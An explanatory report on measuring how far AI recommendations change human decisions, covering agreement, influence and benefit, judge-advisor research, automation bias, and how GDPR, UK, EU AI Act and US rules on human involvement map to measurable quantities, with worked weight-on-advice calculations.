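# Measuring how much AI recommendations change human decisions, and when the measures are valid

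## Agreement, influence and benefit: three different things to measure

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system makes a recommendation and a person makes the decision. Organisations use it in fields such as medicine, finance, security and recruitment. It differs from full automation, where the system acts by itself or acts unless a human overseer stops it. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (Baines, Dalal and colleagues, 2024) makes this distinction and limits its review of 120 articles to AI that leaves the decision to the human. Auditors, regulators and researchers who study such systems want to know how much the recommendation changed the person's decision, and whether it improved the decision.

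An officer in a benefits agency might have to decide whether to pay a claim or stop it. The officer has the claimant's form, bank statements and employment history, along with a fraud score that a statistical model has computed from past cases. The score is above the threshold at which the system recommends stopping payment. The officer reads everything and stops the payment. An auditor who later finds this entry in the log can tell that the officer and the system agreed, but not whether the officer would have paid the claim without the score, or whether the claim was fraudulent.

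The agreement rate is the share of cases in which the final human decision matches the AI's recommendation, whatever the reason. An auditor can compute it from a log of recommendations and decisions. Influence is the difference between the decision a person makes with the recommendation and the one the same person would have made without it. To measure influence, the auditor also needs evidence about what that other decision would have been. Benefit is the improvement in the decision, usually measured as accuracy gain, which is the accuracy of people with the AI minus the accuracy of comparable people without it on comparable cases. Measuring benefit requires both a comparison with unaided decisions and a reference standard, meaning an answer to treat as correct, such as the result of a full fraud investigation.

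An invented example shows how much agreement, influence and benefit can differ. Offices A, B and C each handle 100 claims on which the system recommended stopping payment. Suppose we somehow know what the officers would have done without the recommendation, and investigators later establish which claims were fraudulent. In all three offices, the officers still stop every claim they would have stopped unaided.

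| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims officers would have stopped without the recommendation | 93 | 10 | 10 |
| Claims officers stopped with it | 95 | 40 | 14 |
| Agreement rate | 95% | 40% | 14% |
| Decisions that changed | 2 | 30 | 4 |
| Changes for the better | 1 | 15 | 4 |
| Changes for the worse | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| Net gain in correct decisions | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Officers in Office A almost always agreed with the system, but they would have made nearly the same decisions without it. In Office B, the recommendations changed 30 decisions, even though officers went against them in 60 cases. An auditor who saw only the agreement rates would call the officers in A compliant and those in B independent, when in fact the recommendations influenced the officers in B more. The 30 changes in B did not improve accuracy, because 15 stopped fraudulent claims and 15 stopped honest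 ones. If all 30 claims had been fraudulent, agreement and influence would have been the same, but accuracy would have risen by 30 percentage points.

Office C has low agreement and few changed decisions, but every change corrected a mistake. If the four claims belonged to one fraud ring drawing $200,000 a year, the system may well have saved more than it cost. However, recommendations cannot correct more decisions than they change, so four changes in 100 can add at most four percentage points of accuracy. A system with little influence can therefore have a large benefit only if the few cases it changes matter a great deal.

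Agreement is easy to compute, but it does not establish influence or benefit. Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a match with the AI does not show whether the person was already right or how the advice affected them. They screened 729 search results for studies that measured whether people follow AI advice when it is correct and reject it when it is wrong, and they kept 22. Several of the excluded studies had recorded only accuracy, agreement or switching. The difference matters where the law requires human oversight, because an officer who checks each claim and one who copies the recommendation can leave identical logs.

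### The judge-advisor experiment

Psychologists studying advice between people developed a way to separate influence from agreement. In a judge-advisor experiment, a participant called the judge gives an initial judgment, sees the advice, and then gives a final judgment, so the researcher can see how far the judgment moved. A judge who guesses that a stranger weighs 143 pounds, reads advice of 163 and settles on 153 has moved half the distance to the advice. That fraction, called the weight on advice, is the standard measure for numerical judgments. A judge who guesses 163 from the start and keeps that answer agrees with the advice but has not moved.

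The set-up goes back to Sniezek and Buckley's *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995). Decision research had mostly studied people deciding alone, and according to Chang's *Is It Best to Have It All* (2014), Sniezek and Buckley wanted to study the social side of important decisions. They found, among other things, that judges relied more on confident advisors than on hesitant ones. Later researchers have used the design for judgment tasks, in which people estimate a quantity such as a product's sales, and for choice tasks, in which they pick one of several options. The benefits officer's decision is a choice task with two options.

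Most of this research comes from the laboratory. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covered 143 articles from 2006 to 2020, about 82 percent of which used laboratory experiments. In the typical experiment, a student or lay participant answers quantitative questions, sees an anonymous peer's unsolicited opinion, and revises within minutes for a small payment. A benefits officer has a caseload, a supervisor and claimants who may appeal, so a laboratory figure is weak evidence of what the same advice would do in the agency. The review also treats the use of advice and its outcomes as separate stages, which correspond to influence and benefit.

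Participants have to give their initial judgment before they see the advice, because they may not be able to reconstruct it accurately afterwards. In the first experiment of *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis* (Koehler and Beauregard, 2006), 120 students worked in groups of three to guess the years of 100 historical events. One student, the advisor, guessed first. A second guessed before seeing the advisor's answer, and a third guessed after seeing it. All three then rated how likely the advisor was to be close to the truth. By then the second and third students had the same information, so they should have been equally confident in the advisor if they simply weighed the advice as evidence. However, the students who saw the advice before guessing were more confident. Koehler and Beauregard conclude from this and two further experiments that the advice had shifted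 what these students took to be their own independent view, apparently without their noticing, and then seemed to confirm it.

An auditor therefore can't reliably measure influence by asking the officer afterwards, "What would you have decided without the score?" Seeing the score has probably already moved the officer's answer towards it, so the auditor will underestimate the influence. The judge-advisor design avoids this problem, but Koehler and Beauregard point out that asking people for an answer both before and after the advice may alter how they use it. Twenty of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review took people through the decision in sequence, and only four showed the advice together with the case. Many working systems show the two together. The benefits officer, for example, sees the score and the file on one screen and never commits to an initial judgment.

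### From human advisors to algorithms

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, trace stories about experts who distrust formulas to the psychologist Paul Meehl. He argued in a 1954 book that statistical formulas predicted better than clinicians, and the clinicians did not believe him. The stories became received wisdom, and decades passed before anyone tested them. The judge-advisor experiment suited this well because a researcher could keep the advice identical and change only its labelled source.

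In *The relative influence of advice from human experts and statistical methods* (Önkal, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), participants forecast stock prices, received advice and then adjusted their forecasts. Half believed the advice came from a human expert and half believed it came from a statistical method. The second group discounted the advice much more heavily. Logg and colleagues found the opposite. Their 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then saw advice of 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. Those who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved 45 percent of the way towards it on average, compared with 30 percent for those who thought it came from other people. The results may conflict partly because Önkal and colleagues compared the statistical method with an expert, while Logg and colleagues compared the algorithm with ordinary participants.

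Experiments of this kind measure the effect of the label, but they do not by themselves show whether greater influence is beneficial. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) reports a case where greater influence brought no extra gain in accuracy. More than 1,100 people recruited online received identical advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human. When dating paintings, people revised their answers more often under the AI label, and their accuracy rose by 11.8 percentage points, compared with 7.1 under the human label. When spotting sarcasm in online posts, they revised more often under the human label, but accuracy rose by 3.3 points under both labels. Vodrahalli and colleagues attribute this to the advice being wrong more often on the sarcasm task, so some of the extra revisions replaced right answers with wrong ones.

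### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. The term "algorithm aversion" comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) and means the tendency to prefer a human forecaster to an algorithm that forecasts better.

The classic demonstration of automation bias used a basic flight simulator. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave some participants a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), half of the 80 student volunteers flew with the aid, and those who had only their instruments did better.

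*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, links automation bias to two kinds of error. A commission error means acting on a wrong recommendation, as when the officer stops an honest claim because its score is high. An omission error means failing to act because the system raised no alarm, as when the officer pays an unflagged fraudulent claim. An auditor who computes agreement only over flagged claims will miss every omission error. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish weak from strong automation bias, a difference that matters for blame. In the weak form, the person follows the system without looking at easily available contrary evidence. In the strong form, the person knows of that evidence and follows the system anyway.

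Dietvorst and colleagues studied the reverse failure. In the first of their five studies, 361 participants played admissions officers and predicted how well business students had done. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true results, some made 15 forecasts of their own, some did both and some did neither. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students. The model was more accurate than the humans in all five studies, but participants who had seen it perform, and so had seen its errors, were less likely to choose it than those who had not. This was true even of participants who had seen it outperform them.

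Logg and colleagues point out that participants in this work who had not seen the model perform chose it more often than they chose themselves, yet other researchers often cite the work as proof that people dislike algorithms in general. The average across the literature also depends on the setting. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, reports a preference for AI of 0.27 standard deviations where people think the AI is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment, and a preference for humans of 0.50 standard deviations elsewhere. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, argue that resistance to AI is changing quickly and often reflects the research method.

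An auditor cannot detect overreliance or underreliance from an agreement rate. The officers in Office A, for example, agreed with the system 95% of the time but hardly relied on it. Overreliance implies that the person would have decided better by following the AI less, and underreliance that they would have done better by following it more. An auditor needs a reference standard to establish either.

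### Why stated trust is a poor substitute for behaviour

Asking staff how much they trust a system doesn't measure how much they rely on it, because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Many organisations will still be inclined to ask, since a questionnaire is far easier to run than an experiment. Raees and Papangelis describe how trust and reliance can differ. A person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it, like an officer whose targets leave no time to check the files. Another may trust a system highly because it tends to share their opinions, in which case the trust reflects agreement that would have existed anyway.

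Experiments also suggest that what people say about advice may not match how much it influences them. Logg and colleagues cite evidence that people stick to their intuitive answer even while acknowledging that another is more likely to be correct, so someone can endorse an advisor and then ignore the advice. Koehler and Beauregard's students seemed not to realise how much the advice had influenced them. In the 2025 meta-analysis, the preference for AI was stronger in studies that measured attitudes than in studies that measured behaviour. Because this compares different studies, it does not prove that the same people say one thing and do another, but a survey and a behavioural test of the same system could lead to different conclusions.

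The respondent's role also matters. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that separates bystanders, who rate advice without acting on it, from decision-makers, who must choose whether to follow it. A survey about a hypothetical fraud score puts the officer in the bystander's position. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments since 2020, Irlenbusch (2026) proposes understanding trust as calibrated reliance, meaning that people rely on a system as much as its quality warrants. On that reading, a high trust score is desirable only if the system is good enough to justify it, which the questionnaire cannot establish. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected subjective ratings alongside behavioural measures. Once the auditor has established from the decisions how often an officer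 follows or rejects recommendations, ratings can help to explain why.

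## What the law asks, and which measure could answer it

Several laws apply different rules to a decision depending on how much a person and a machine each contributed to it. If the machine contributed too much, the agency may have to give people an explanation and a human review, or stop using the system. Legislators did not choose phrases such as "solely automated" or "meaningful human involvement" with statistics in mind, so an auditor has to work out which quantity each phrase implies. An agency can have good evidence about one of these quantities and none about another.

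### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies when a decision about a person rests "solely" on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects (Rijo 2026, *Explaining automated decision-making*). Refusing someone a social benefit, for example, has a legal effect. The law permits such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents.

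Measurement is unnecessary when a decision is fully automated, because there is no human contribution to estimate. In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority announced a fine of about €825 million against Uber, whose software had suspended drivers who were suspected of fraud or had low customer ratings. The authority found that these decisions were fully automated, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) quotes the authority's deputy chair as saying that a human should have reviewed the decisions first. Uber has appealed.

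The benefits officer from the earlier example is a harder case, because an officer takes every decision. The EU's data protection authorities addressed this in guidelines they last revised in 2018, which Spain's authority, the AEPD, quotes in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*. An organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and someone who routinely applies automated profiles "without any actual influence on the result" does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

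"Actual influence on the result" implies a comparison between the final decisions and what would have happened if the system's output had taken effect automatically, because the auditor wants to know what the person added. If every recommendation to stop payment would have stopped payment, the officer changed the outcome in exactly those cases where the final decision differs from the recommendation. The share of these cases is the override rate, which an auditor can read from the log. The recommendation's influence on the officer's decision is defined by a different comparison, and the log does not show it.

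The two numbers can differ widely. In Office A, removing the officers would have changed 5 of the 100 outcomes, and removing the system would have changed 2. In Office B, the figures are 60 and 30.

A low override rate does not prove that the review was token. The officers in Office A would have stopped most of the claims anyway, so they had little to override even if they read every file. The auditor therefore also needs evidence about the review itself, such as which documents the officer opened and how much time was available. The AEPD gives the example of a reviewer who must check 100 reports of 100 pages every day, which means reading 21 pages a minute. Similarly, if reading a file properly takes ten minutes, a benefits officer who decides 160 claims in an eight-hour day can have read at most 48 of the files, or 30%.

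Article 22 may change. The European Commission proposed turning its prohibition into a permission with conditions, according to *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) by the digital-rights group EDRi, which opposes the idea. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that member states' first compromise text dropped the change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the EU institutions will negotiate next. The existing text applies until those negotiations finish.

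### The SCHUFA ruling and the influence of a score

In many lending decisions, one company computes a credit score and another decides whether to lend. On 7 December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. As Rijo points out, this brought the companies that compute scores within Article 22, along with the lenders.

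Under the ruling, the relevant quantity is the score's effect on the bank. To measure it, a researcher could remove the score and see how many decisions change, or keep the application the same and swap a low score for a high one. The two methods may give different answers. Both have to use test files, because a false score would harm real applicants.

Suppose loan officers review 100 test applications from people with weak finances. They refuse 90 when a low score is attached, 80 when they see no score, and 25 when the researcher attaches a high score. Removing the low score changes the refusal rate by only 10 percentage points, because the officers can still see the weak finances. Replacing it with a high score changes the rate by 65 points. The bank's lawyers could cite the 10-point change to argue that the score hardly matters, and an applicant's lawyers could cite the 65-point change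 to argue that the officers follow the score almost regardless of the applicant's finances.

The swap seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "draws strongly", since a bank can rely heavily on a score even when it would have refused the applicant based on the rest of the file. However, the phrase does not specify which comparison is right or how large the difference must be. A court might also give more weight to the bank's written lending policy than to either experiment.

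### Meaningful human involvement in UK law

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. These took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, as Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to assess someone.

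The consequences are milder than in the EU. An organisation may generally automate significant decisions if it tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data, such as health records. For most organisations, then, the measurement determines whether they must provide these safeguards, not whether they may use the system.

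The Act applies a weaker test to the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence the decision". An auditor can check for this opportunity by inspecting the procedure and the software. The process would pass even if staff accepted every recommendation for a year, whereas under Article 22A that record would be a reason to ask whether their involvement was meaningful.

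The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains the main test in terms of both what a person can do and what they actually do. Its *Meaningful human involvement* contrasts two situations. In one, a person can exercise real influence before the decision applies and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. In the other, the person applies the system's output without meaningfully considering whether it was appropriate. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* finds similar conditions in the ICO's draft guidance, including a review while the outcome can still change.

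That guidance is still a draft. The ICO (2026) consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May, and the law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version later in the year (*AI and recruitment*). The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September (UK government, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*, 2026). On 13 November, the regulator still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming (ICO, *AdTech 3.0*, 2026). The final guidance will inform a statutory code of practice (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026).

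Under a separate UK requirement, central government departments must publish details of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions with public effect. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, reports that the public register held more than 100 systems by November 2025, including tools for detecting welfare fraud. A department that wanted to test whether its fraud score belonged on the register would need to compare decisions made with and without the score, because the override rate would not be enough.

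### The rejected "red" candidates

The same impact assessment cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they check automated outputs, and 2% reported no oversight. The ICO's inquiry into recruitment gives reason to doubt such answers. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, the ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions.

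Most of these employers believed that their tools only supported decisions. They required hiring managers to look at candidates' scores, usually on a dashboard, and to choose manually who progressed. However, the ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to review low-scoring candidates' scores or answers. In its case study, a tool labels candidates red, amber or green and shows their answers to its questions. The manager is trained to review everyone but concentrates on the green candidates, may review some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicks the button.

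The ICO assesses human involvement decision by decision, and an average across the whole process can hide decisions that had little of it. Suppose a tool labels 200 candidates green and 600 red, leaving amber aside, and treat the labels as recommendations to advance or reject. The manager reads every green application and turns down 80 of them, then rejects all 600 red candidates after a glance. The override rate is 80 out of 800, or 10%, which might look like evidence of active review. But the rate is 40% for green candidates and zero for red. An employer that reported only the overall rate would miss the 600 people to whom the safeguards apply.

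The manager's rejection of all 600 does not settle the matter either, because all of them might have been unsuitable. In the ICO's case, the glance is what counts against the manager. An employer could look for such glances in system logs by checking how often managers open a red candidate's answers and for how long. It could also ask a second manager to assess a random sample of red applications with the colours hidden. If that manager would have advanced 30 out of 100, the colour or the glance is probably causing the first manager to reject some candidates who would otherwise have advanced.

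Employers cannot show that a person was involved in a hiring decision by pointing to the people who configured the tool. The ICO accepts that hiring managers and psychologists often help to design the scoring, but they do that work before any real candidate applies, and it cannot alter a particular outcome. Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* reports that the ICO also expects recruiters to test regularly for bias and review it monthly. That monitoring doesn't show human involvement either, because a bias review can compare outcomes between groups of candidates without revealing whether a manager considered any of them.

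### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places separate duties on the developers and users of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including many used in recruitment, credit and public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to make effective human oversight possible. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its outputs. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

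These duties do not apply yet. Amendments that came into force in July 2026 moved the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as recruitment, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date are largely exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

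*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) argues that Article 14 of the AI Act gives people a structurally different role from the one Article 22 is usually read to require. It compares the person under Article 22 to a gate, because nothing happens until they act. An overseer under the AI Act is more like a switch, because the system runs by default and the person can step in to stop or change it. For example, an officer who must sign each decision is a gate, however routine the signature, while a supervisor who watches a payment system that acts by itself is a switch.

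An overseer can do the job well without changing any outputs. When the system makes no errors, an attentive overseer and one who isn't watching leave identical records. Baum and Laux point out that watching without intervening has no causal effect on the output, yet it is much of effective oversight, because the overseer would have prevented a defective output. The measure that fits Article 14 is therefore the share of wrong outputs that the overseer catches.

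Suppose two supervisors each see 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong, and each overrides 25. The first catches 15 of the errors and overrides 10 correct outputs. The second catches one error and overrides 24 correct outputs. Both have an override rate of 2.5%, but the first detected 75% of the errors and the second 5%. To measure these detection rates, the auditor needs a reference standard or test cases with planted errors.

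Under the Act, a system's influence on decisions also helps determine whether it is high-risk. Article 6 exempts a system in one of the listed fields if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. A company claiming that its system has no material influence would need evidence about decisions with and without the system. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so the supplier of a fraud score could not rely on it.

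### Three rules from the United States

California's privacy regulator has adopted rules for technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. By Rijo's account, the state approved them on 23 September 2025, and the duties on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027. These duties do not apply to a business if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This test resembles the British one, and the relevant evidence is much the same, namely how many decisions received a review that meets all three conditions. A manager who reads only the score fails the second condition, even if they often disagree with the score.

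Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, as passed in 2024, covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. To count as substantial, a factor only had to assist the decision and be capable of altering its outcome. A system that changes one decision in 1,000 could therefore qualify, so an auditor would test whether the system changes any decisions rather than how many. In 2025 lawmakers postponed the Act's start to 30 June 2026, and it is worth checking the current statute before relying on the 2024 definition.

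New York City has enforced its law on automated hiring tools, Local Law 144, since July 2023. The law applies when a tool substantially assists or replaces an employer's discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions that came from other factors.

An employer can apply the weight test easily if it uses a written formula, but a criterion's formal weight differs from its actual influence. Suppose the tool's score counts for 40% of a candidate's total, the interview for 35% and experience for 25%, each marked out of 100. The tool has the largest weight, so the law applies. Yet if the tool gives every candidate between 80 and 85, its scores change the gap between two candidates' totals by at most two points, while interview marks ranging from 20 to 100 can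 change it by up to 28. The interview will decide most outcomes. Where managers combine the criteria in their heads, a researcher would have to estimate the weights from past decisions with a statistical model. Those estimates become unreliable when candidates who do well on one criterion also tend to do well on the others.

### What regulators say about measuring

Most official guidance describes the conditions for a good review and leaves measurement to the organisation. The Dutch authority's 2025 guidelines offer examples and questions about people, technology, design, process and governance, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025). The AEPD recommends assessing a reviewer's authority, training, independence and means. These checks can identify people who could not have affected the outcome, such as the prison officer in one of the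 AEPD's examples, who has no power to alter an algorithm's prediction that an inmate will reoffend. The checks do not show how often reviewers who have the power to change the outcome use it.

The ICO moved closer to measurement in 2019, when it advised organisations to watch for reviewers who routinely agree with the AI and cannot show that they genuinely assessed the case (Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making*, 2019). The second condition protects conscientious reviewers who routinely agree with the AI because it is accurate.

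The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, went further in May 2026 with its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, which names override frequency and error detection rate as indicators of oversight. It recommends recording and analysing every override, auditing a sample of the decision log (10%, for example), and introducing simulated anomalies to see how accurately and quickly operators respond. It also recommends measuring how oversight affects the quality of decisions. If the system's recommendations are right in 80 cases out of 100 and the final decisions are right in 84, the reviewers raised the share of correct decisions by four percentage points. This differs from the accuracy gain because the baseline is the system alone.

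The checklist also recommends periodically testing how operators decide without the system. The EDPS lists these tests among its measures against blind trust, but an agency could also use them to estimate the system's influence if the test cases resemble those staff normally see.

The EDPS states that the checklist is not a formal tool for assessing compliance, so an institution could tick every box and still break the law. According to the checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly has design faults and should not be used until they are fixed, so frequent overrides are not a sign of success.

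No legal text or ruling described here sets a numerical threshold for how much a person or a system must contribute. The EDPS checklist, the AEPD's advice and the ICO's recruitment findings don't set one either, and none of them mentions weight on advice. New York City's comparison of criteria comes closest, but it ranks the tool's score against other factors and does not measure how far a person moved towards that score. British ministers could introduce a threshold, because Article 22D lets them define by regulation when human involvement is meaningful. Until they do, an agency's reported override rate of 5% is evidence, but it does not by itself determine whether the agency has complied.

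Weight on advice may be missing partly because it requires a person to give a numerical estimate before seeing the recommendation, while most of these laws concern decisions to accept or refuse someone. It could still be evidence where officials set an amount, such as a credit limit or a monthly repayment. The table below gives the quantity that best fits each of the other questions.

| Legal question | Quantity to estimate | Evidence needed |
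|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22: did the reviewer actually influence the result? | Override rate, and the share of cases that received a real review | Decision log; records of files opened and time available |
| SCHUFA: does the lender draw strongly on the score? | Change in the refusal rate when the same files carry a different score, or none | Experiment with test files |
| UK GDPR Article 22A: was human involvement meaningful in this decision? | Share of decisions that a person actively considered before they took effect, for each score band | Review records by band; a second review with scores hidden |
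| UK intelligence services: could a person accept, reject or influence the decision? | None; the opportunity either exists or does not | Inspection of the procedure and software |
| AI Act Articles 14 and 26: can the overseer catch and correct errors? | Share of wrong outputs overridden, and share of correct outputs overridden by mistake | Reference standard or planted errors |
| AI Act Article 6: does the system materially influence outcomes? | Influence: decisions with the system compared with decisions without it | Comparison with unaided decisions |
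| California: did a person with authority analyse the output and other information? | Share of decisions with a review that meets all three conditions | Review records, training records and job descriptions |
| Colorado (2024 wording): can the output alter the outcome? | Whether any decision changes when the output changes | Experiment with test files |
| New York City: does the score outweigh every other criterion? | Weight of each criterion in the decision | Written formula, or a statistical model of past decisions |

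## Weight on advice: computing it for numerical judgments

When a decision is an amount, such as a credit limit or a prison sentence in months, an auditor can compute the weight on advice, which many researchers call "weight of advice":

weight on advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a loan officer reads an application and writes down a credit limit of $10,000. The bank's AI system then recommends $16,000, which is $6,000 higher. The weight on advice depends on the officer's final limit.

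| Final limit | Calculation | Weight on advice |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0 / 6,000 | 0 |
| $12,400 | 2,400 / 6,000 | 0.4 |
| $16,000 | 6,000 / 6,000 | 1 |
| $17,200 | 7,200 / 6,000 | 1.2 |
| $9,400 | −600 / 6,000 | −0.1 |

A weight above 1 means that the officer went past the recommendation. The officer may have rechecked the file because the figure was high and found income they had missed. A negative weight means that the officer moved away from the recommendation, perhaps suspecting that it didn't account for a debt. The formula also works when the advice is lower than the initial estimate. If the system recommends $6,000 and the officer comes down from $10,000 to $8,400, the weight is −1,600 / −4,000, which is again 0.4. Some analysts use absolute distances, but then a move away from the advice looks like a move towards it.

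If the system recommends exactly $10,000, the same as the officer's initial estimate, the distance between them is zero and the weight is undefined. The recommendation may still have made the officer more confident, but this measure cannot detect that. The auditor has to exclude these cases and should report their number. If the initial estimate matched the recommendation in 70 cases out of 100, the mean weight describes only the other 30.

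Because the weight is a proportion, it does not show how many dollars the limit changed by. An officer who gives a weight of 0.8 to advice $1,000 away from the initial estimate changes the limit by $800, while one who gives a weight of 0.2 to advice $20,000 away changes it by $4,000. An auditor should therefore also report the average change in dollars. Both figures assume that the officer would have kept the initial estimate without the advice, so they ignore any change that a second look alone would have produced.

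### Where the measure comes from, and typical values

Researchers commonly credit the formula to Harvey and Fischer's 1997 article on taking advice and to later work by the psychologist Ilan Yaniv. In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) reports that Harvey and Fischer's participants, who learned to make estimates from cues, moved about 20–30% of the way towards an advisor's recommendation.

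In Yaniv's first study, 30 students estimated the years of 15 historical events. They then saw each question again with their own answer and that of another student, the advisor, and earned a small bonus for accurate final answers. In the sample question, about the opening of the Suez Canal, the participant's answer was 1905 and the advisor's was 1830. A participant who then settled on 1885 would have moved 20 of the 75 years towards the advice, a weight of 0.27, which was also the mean weight across the study. The advisors were about as accurate as the participants, yet 28 of the 30 participants gave the advice a mean weight below 0.5. Psychologists call this tendency to favour one's own estimate egocentric discounting. Yaniv attributes it to people knowing the reasons for their own opinion but not for the advisor's. Participants whose initial answers were more accurate gave the advice less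 weight (0.20, compared with 0.33 for the rest).

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) is the largest collection of such figures, combining 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested it was low quality, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Age, gender and the individualism of the participants' culture made no detectable difference. Bailey and colleagues finished searching the literature in early 2021, so these averages predate today's AI assistants.

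The available figures for AI advice, including Logg and colleagues' 45%, lie in the same range. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, report average weights of 0.38 for an employer's AI system, 0.41 for a personal AI assistant and 0.44 for a human expert. A mean weight of 0.4 among a bank's officers is therefore similar to laboratory results, but that doesn't make it the right weight for the bank's system. Kostopoulou (2026), in *Advice taking in medical decision making*, links clinicians' preference for their own judgment over statistical algorithms to research on advice, where egocentric discounting is among the most consistent findings.

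Weights on advice measured in the laboratory may be somewhat too high for workplaces where advice arrives unexpectedly. The dissertation *Advanced Statistical Modeling of Ecological Constraints in Information Sampling and Utilization* (2023) reports that people give advice more weight when they expect to receive it, as participants in a standard judge-advisor experiment do.

### Small gaps, extreme values and averages

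An analyst who has the initial estimates, recommendations and final estimates must still make several choices before reporting a single weight on advice. Suppose an officer handles 20 applications and initially estimates $10,000 for each. In 19 of them, the system recommends $14,000 and the officer settles on $11,200, a weight of 0.3. In the last, the system recommends $10,100 and the officer rounds up to $10,500. This last weight is 5, because the officer moved $500 when the advice was $100 away.

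| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Average all 20 weights | 0.535 |
| Truncate each weight to between 0 and 1, then average | 0.335 |
| Drop cases where the gap is under $500, then average | 0.300 |
| Fit one regression line to all 20 cases | 0.300 |

One rounded figure nearly doubles the plain average. Truncation replaces the 5 with a 1, which reduces the distortion but does not remove it. Truncation can also make advice appear to have influence when it has none. For example, an officer who ignores the system but is inconsistent might start at $10,000 and end at $11,000 half the time and $9,000 the other half. If the advice is always $10,500, the weights are 2 and −2, and their average is correctly zero. After truncation they become 1 and 0, and the average is 0.5.

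Dropping cases with small gaps avoids these unstable ratios, but the average then describes only the remaining cases, and people weigh near and distant advice differently. In Yaniv's second study, the more knowledgeable participants gave a weight of 0.33 to near advice, 0.27 to advice at an intermediate distance and 0.17 to far advice. The less knowledgeable participants gave weights of 0.44, 0.53 and 0.49. Dropping the near third would lower the first group's average from 0.26 to 0.22 and raise the second group's from 0.49 to 0.51, so the exclusion alone would widen the difference between the groups.

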